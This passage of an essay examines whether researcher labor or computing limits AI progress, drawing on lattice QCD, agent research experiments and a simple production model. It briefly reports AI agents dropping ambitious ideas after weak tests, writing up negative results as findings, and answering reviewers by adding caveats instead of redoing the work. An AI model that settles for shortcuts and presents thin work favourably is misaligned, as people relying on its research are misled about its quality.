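If $A_1$ and $A_2$ both start at 1, making $A_2$ a hundred times better raises $A$ from 0.5 to 0.99, and after that further progress depends almost entirely on improving $A_1$. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in work that is easy to verify. Some of these improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

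### Two research questions given to agents

For work that is hard to verify, the best outside evidence is a small experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional money for graphics processors. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

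They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents debugged their machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to do things like fix a bug in the agent software, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to run into errors they could not resolve.

The agents also started with ideas much like those of the original authors. But they gave up on their more ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial data, and wrote up the negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting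 again.

One agent used just over a third of its budget for the model and the other about 40%, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to spend the rest. By the queue test, computing did not limit these projects. They lacked the judgment of experienced researchers, and running more copies of the same agent would probably not have provided it.

This is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the rejections were not close, and a run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the result may be out of date. Anthropic's own comparison is more favorable to AI judgment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than its human researchers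 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But a single decision is a much smaller test than a whole project, and the company was judging its own product.

Agents are far better at reproducing existing research than at starting new research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Most of the agents' successes in lattice QCD have also been on calculations with known answers.

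### Four differences from lattice QCD

Ideas in lattice QCD can keep their value for decades, as several did in the kaon calculation, because the underlying theory does not change. AI models keep changing, so old solutions lose their value. Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithm that was good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. Researchers therefore have to keep deciding what to try next, which those at OpenAI still mostly do themselves. This makes research labor more likely to limit progress in AI than in lattice QCD. The best objection is that old experiments lose their value too, and repeating them takes more computing each time because the models have grown. In the frontier-experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, this is why labor is such a poor substitute for computing.

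AI research also differs from lattice QCD in how results can be checked. Lattice calculations have to satisfy exact relations, which Lundstrum used to test his agents' diagrams. No such relation can show that a new training method is a good idea, or that a promising result will hold in a larger model. Skilled people therefore have to spend more time on evaluation, which again makes labor more likely to limit progress. However, much of AI development may consist of improving something a program can measure, such as training speed. Agents have already beaten a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. This kind of work is easier to check than a baryon correlator with no reference result. How much labor limits AI development depends heavily on how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

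Labor supply, by contrast, is much less likely to limit AI development on tasks that AI can do reliably. Lattice QCD specialists take a long time to train and often leave the field, whereas once an AI system can do a job, a company can run thousands of copies the same day. In about ten weeks, the total working time of OpenAI's agents rose from less than that of its researchers to three times as much. But copies share the same weaknesses, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly the same failures even in models from two different companies. A large number of agents may therefore supply a lot of one kind of labor but very little of another.

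Finally, AI labor runs on the same chips as the experiments. A graduate student in lattice QCD uses no supercomputer time while thinking about a matching factor, but every hour of an agent's work takes computing that could have trained a test model. Suppose that a company has two units of computing and can use each for experiments or for one unit of AI labor. With $\alpha=0.5$, an even split is best and gives $Y=1$. If better algorithms then let each unit of computing supply 100 times as much labor, the best split changes:

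| | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing for experiments | 91% | 1% |
| Output $Y$ | 3.3 | 50.5 |

If labor and experiments are complements, the company needs few chips for its agents and gives the rest to experiments. Its output more than triples, compared with a gain of 1.98 when the computing for experiments was fixed. If they are substitutes, it moves nearly all its chips to the agents. OpenAI has been moving in that direction. It reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues think agents still accounted for a small part of research spending.

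A company that can use chips to supply labor is less likely to run short of labor while it has chips to spare. It will shift chips between AI labor and other computing until an extra chip is about as valuable in either use, so a shortage of AI labor becomes part of a general shortage of computing. The strongest objection is that chips can supply only the labor that AI systems are able to do. Kirgis and colleagues' agents left most of their budget unspent, and OpenAI's agents needed a person's help in more than half of their successful longer tasks. If those human contributions are complements to everything else, they will determine the pace of progress however the company divides its chips.
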